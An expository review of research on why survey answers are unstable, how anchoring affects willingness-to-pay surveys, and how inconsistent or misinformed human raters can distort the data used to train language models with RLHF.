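In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) argue that neither a lack of opinions nor bad questions explains why survey answers are unstable. They asked people the same two-option question twice in one survey, with a few similar questions in between to disguise the repetition. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random. Rewriting four questions from a national election survey to meet modern standards made no significant difference to how often people changed their answers.

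They also tested an idea they take from Zaller and Feldman (1992), that people have conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer with whichever is most on their minds at the time. If so, asking the same leading question before both repeats should have made the answers more consistent, but it had almost no effect.

Jenke and King think that people choose partly at random even when they know which option is better. In one survey, they told people that Candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being better for them and the country, then asked them to vote for four offices. Voting for A every time gave the best chance of being right, but 45% of people didn't do so. Across eight similar experiments, about half didn't. But someone who votes for Candidate B for one of the four offices may be hedging deliberately rather than choosing at random.

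The 23% figure fits two different populations. In Converse's model, 54% of people would always give the same answer and 46% would toss a coin. Alternatively, everyone could have a preference but give the other answer about 13% of the time. In the first population, an observer should ignore the coin-tossers' answers, which are nearly half of the total, if he can identify them. In the second, he should give every answer the same moderate weight, because each multiplies the odds that the person prefers that option by about 6.5. Asking each person four times would help to tell the populations apart, since 17% of people in the first would give each answer twice, compared with 8% in the second.

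In Freeder and colleagues' results, people who knew the candidates' positions on some of the four issues had correlations between 0.54 and 0.79. This suggests that stability varies by degree and is lowest among people who know least about the debate.

### Putting a price on a habitat

Governments sometimes want to know what people would pay to protect a habitat that nobody can buy. In a contingent valuation survey, an interviewer describes a plan and asks, for example, whether a household would pay £20 a year for it. A panel of economists recommended a single yes-or-no question in its 1993 guidelines for an American government agency. One answer shows only whether the household values the plan at more or less than £20, so many researchers follow a "yes" with a higher amount and a "no" with a lower one. However, the first amount may act as an anchor for the second answer.

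Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *Contrasting NOAA guidelines with learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, gave people practice within the survey to test three views of where their answers come from. People might arrive with well-formed values, discover their values through repetition, or give consistent answers that depend on an arbitrary first figure. The results favoured the second view, because with repetition answers moved towards what standard economic theory predicts and the usual signs of anchoring on the first figure disappeared.

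This is evidence against extending Ariely and colleagues' conclusions about unpleasant noises to every unfamiliar good. But respondents in surveys like this don't pay the amounts or visit the habitat, so they may have learned how the questions work without learning what the habitat is worth to them.

*Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, a later test of the same design by Aravena, Hutchinson and colleagues, distinguishes values that people discover from values that are consistent but shaped by the previous amount. As in the noise auctions, researchers can tell these apart by starting similar groups at different amounts.

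Familiarity could change the average answer, the spread of answers, or both. Suppose the average household values protecting a marsh at £30 a year, and people move a third of the way from their own value towards the first amount they hear. People who hear £60 first will answer as if the average were £40, and people who hear £15 first will answer as if it were £25. Bateman and colleagues found that practice removes this kind of error in the average.

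Removing the anchor may not make the answers less scattered, because some households care more about marshes than others and some are guessing. If the answers have a standard deviation of £30, the average from a survey of 900 households will usually be within £2 of the true average. But if every household hears £60 first, the survey average will be about £10 too high, however many households take part. A government that only wants the average should therefore worry more about the anchor than about the scatter. Someone who wants to know what the marsh is worth to one household also has to worry about guessing, and could ask that household again later to see how much its answer changes.

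### Ratings that train language models

Companies use people's judgments to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual method. People compare two answers to the same question and say which is better. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give answers scores that would explain those comparisons, usually by assuming a version of the Boltzmann rule. The company then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. One rater's judgment can therefore affect answers to questions she has never seen.

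Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should first check whether the ratings express preferences at all. They distinguish four types of response:

| Type | Where the rating comes from | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to give a score | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater puts a judgment together from whatever she notices | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
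| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the answer or misunderstands the task | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may be vague | Use it for training |

They suggest four checks to tell these apart. A developer can ask the same question again later, reword it, reverse the order of the two answers, or see whether a rater takes a similar position on different questions about the same value. None of these checks would detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting while her colleagues take it to mean informative. Her ratings would be consistent and would reflect a real preference, but about something the developer hadn't meant to ask.

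Ghafouri and colleagues tried some of the checks on two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people scored replies from several language models. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for the same reply to the same message differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

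These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are, because they leave out everyone who was consistent. The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. The researchers counted all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain such different scores. That is reasonable for "Hello", although a rater may have been comparing the greeting with other replies she had just seen.

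### Unfamiliarity or carelessness

People can give inconsistent ratings even to something as familiar as a greeting. But scoring a greeting out of 100 is an unfamiliar task, and people may not know what would make one a 50 and another an 80.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better view of the role of subject matter. In it, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent apart from their wording:

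| Subject of the pair | Average ratings of the two versions | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| Where bank executives studied | 6 and 6 | 5% |

Raters were more than four times as likely to be inconsistent about the two technical subjects, as one would expect if they didn't fully understand the requests. But nearly everyone thought the questions about bank executives were harmless, and two scores close to zero can't differ by 30 points. A fairer comparison would use plainly worded requests that people consider moderately harmful. Developers could also have nuclear engineers rate the reactor requests, to see whether knowing the subject reduces the difference.

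The errors about the app seem random, since the averages were only a point apart. For the reactor, the 15-point gap between the averages looks systematic, so adding more raters would not remove it. But the gap may not be an error. Some raters may have seen a real difference between the requests, since one mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown.

Raters were also inconsistent when they needed no special knowledge. Ten percent rated a story about children tormenting a cat as clearly more harmful than a more graphic version. Carelessness may explain this, but some raters may also have had reasons to disagree with the single researcher who decided which request in each pair was worse. For example, the researcher expected people to rate a question about self-injury as less harmful if the person asking said it was for safety. A rater who suspected that this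 was an excuse might not have rated it as less harmful.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear cases. This makes carelessness less likely to be the full explanation, though a rater can pass a check and lose concentration later. Jenke and King's results suggest that some inconsistency might remain even among attentive raters who know the subject well. To find out how much inconsistency unfamiliarity adds, a developer would have to ask the same raters both familiar and unfamiliar questions, each more than once.

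### Dropping the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also divided the PluriHarms raters into more and less consistent halves. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters shifts average ratings by about 13 points and, for 18.6% of requests, reverses the majority verdict on whether the request is harmful.

Their more detailed results imply smaller effects. The 13 points is the gap between the two halves, with the consistent half rating requests as more harmful, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. They also repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two results. Dropping the inconsistent raters alone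 would change about 11% of verdicts, which is still a lot if those verdicts determine what a language model will refuse to do.

The researchers also measured inconsistency in an unusual way. They compared how much a person's ratings varied among requests on the same theme with how much they varied among requests drawn at random from everything that person had rated. Nobody had to answer the same question twice. For example, one request might ask for methods of self-injury and another might ask how to keep a teenager safe from them. A rater who reacts to the topic may give both a 90, while one who considers what each person wants may give the first a 90 and the second a 10. The second rater distinguishes between the requests more carefully, but the measure makes her look less consistent. Her average is also lower, which may partly explain why inconsistent raters seemed more permissive.

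If a developer dropped raters like her, the remaining ratings could teach a language model to refuse to help a worried parent. Even if the measure correctly identified people who were unsure of their views, dropping them would give stricter raters more influence. That might be right if the permissive ratings came from misunderstanding, but the measure can't show that they did. A developer also couldn't easily avoid the problem by choosing different raters in advance, because age, education, politics and other characteristics did little to predict who would be inconsistent.

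### What raters think the system can do

A rater may fully understand two options and still be wrong about what will happen if a system learns from her choice. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose the short road saves ten minutes, and a rater considers going over the cliff as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. She should prefer the short road only if she thinks the chance that the car will go over is below 1%. Two raters who care equally about time and safety will choose differently if one trusts the car and the other doesn't.

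To test whether such beliefs affect real ratings, Dandekar and colleagues showed some people a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then watched pairs of clips, all showing legal driving, and chose between faster and more cautious driving. People who had seen the crashes favoured caution more. A randomly chosen person from that group would be more cautious than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half.

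The evidence is modest. Each group had 46 people after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis also used only choices in which people said they were extremely confident, so it may not apply to choices they were unsure of. Still, the researchers assigned the videos at random, and a short video is unlikely to have changed how much people value their time. A developer who saw only the ratings could easily have mistaken distrust of the car for a greater concern with safety.

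Training can go worse when raters are too optimistic or too pessimistic about an agent's abilities. In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid with cliffs. When the agent could act without error, it scored 7.9 if the simulated raters knew this and 3.5 if they thought it would move at random half the time. When it did move at random half the time, it scored −7.4 if they knew this and −8.5 if they thought it would make no errors. Accurate beliefs usually led to the highest scores, though not at every level of error.

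They recommend showing raters fair examples of how the system currently behaves, because a developer who hid its failures could steer the ratings. They did not test chatbots, but the same problem could arise there. A rater who prefers an answer that tells a patient to see a doctor may dislike medical advice from any machine, or may only think that this one is often wrong. If the machine improves, her rating will be out of date only if she was judging this machine's accuracy.

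### Stand-ins, witnesses and authorities

Whether an inconsistent or uninformed rating is a problem depends on why a developer asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for raters. They may be stand-ins who apply the developer's standards to cases the developer has no time to judge. They may be witnesses who provide evidence about facts or about what their community thinks. Or they may be representatives of the public, with some authority to decide how the system should behave.

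If raters stand in for the developer's own judgment, the developer can check their ratings against its own answers and overrule them when they differ. If raters are used to establish a fact, such as whether a request about reactors is dangerous, it makes sense to choose people who know about reactors. Expertise matters less when the goal is to measure public opinion, because the raters then need to resemble the public. A developer who removes everyone without a settled view will overstate how settled public opinion is.

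If raters have authority, removing the inconsistent ones is harder to justify, much as it would be wrong to disenfranchise a voter for changing her mind. The developer could instead explain the question better and give everyone time to think. Disagreement between raters suggests error when they are applying the developer's standards, but not when they are representing a public that disagrees.

Coyne recommends dividing ratings into separate questions and choosing the appropriate role for raters on each. A developer might ask engineers whether a set of reactor instructions would work, and ask a representative group whether a chatbot should give them to anyone who asks. An ordinary person who knows little about reactors probably couldn't judge the first question well, but she could still answer the second if someone explained what the instructions could do.

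### One reliability number per rater

Some methods account for unreliable raters by estimating a single rationality coefficient, β, for each person. Liu and colleagues point out that this hides differences between kinds of question. Suppose one answer is always better by one unit, and a rater is as consistent as the expert in the earlier example (a β of 2) when comparing recipes, but only as consistent as the novice (0.2) when comparing explanations of reactor safety. If half her ratings are of each kind, she will choose the better answer about 72% of the time, which implies a β of 0.92.

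A developer who used that number everywhere would treat each of her choices as multiplying the odds by 2.5. The right factor is 7.4 for recipes and 1.22 for reactors, so the developer would give her too little influence on recipes and too much on reactors, the questions she understands least. This worry seems realistic, because Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of inconsistency varied more between themes than between people.

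Newer methods let β depend on the type of question or on the rater's background. But even a separate β for every subject would not solve the problem of the woman who had the buttons mixed up. A rater who reliably prefers whichever explanation of reactor safety sounds more confident could have a high β on that subject and still mislead the developer.

Estimating more numbers also takes more data. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of questions, with at least 20 others in between, so that each rater sees 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds only $250 to a $5,000 project. This many repeats would catch people who answer almost at random, but it wouldn't measure anyone's reliability precisely. If a rater gives the same answer on 15 of 20 repeated two-option questions, her true rate of agreement with herself could be from about 53% to 89%. Dividing those 20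 repeats among five topics would leave four for each, and someone who answered by tossing a coin would repeat all four of her earlier answers one time in 16.
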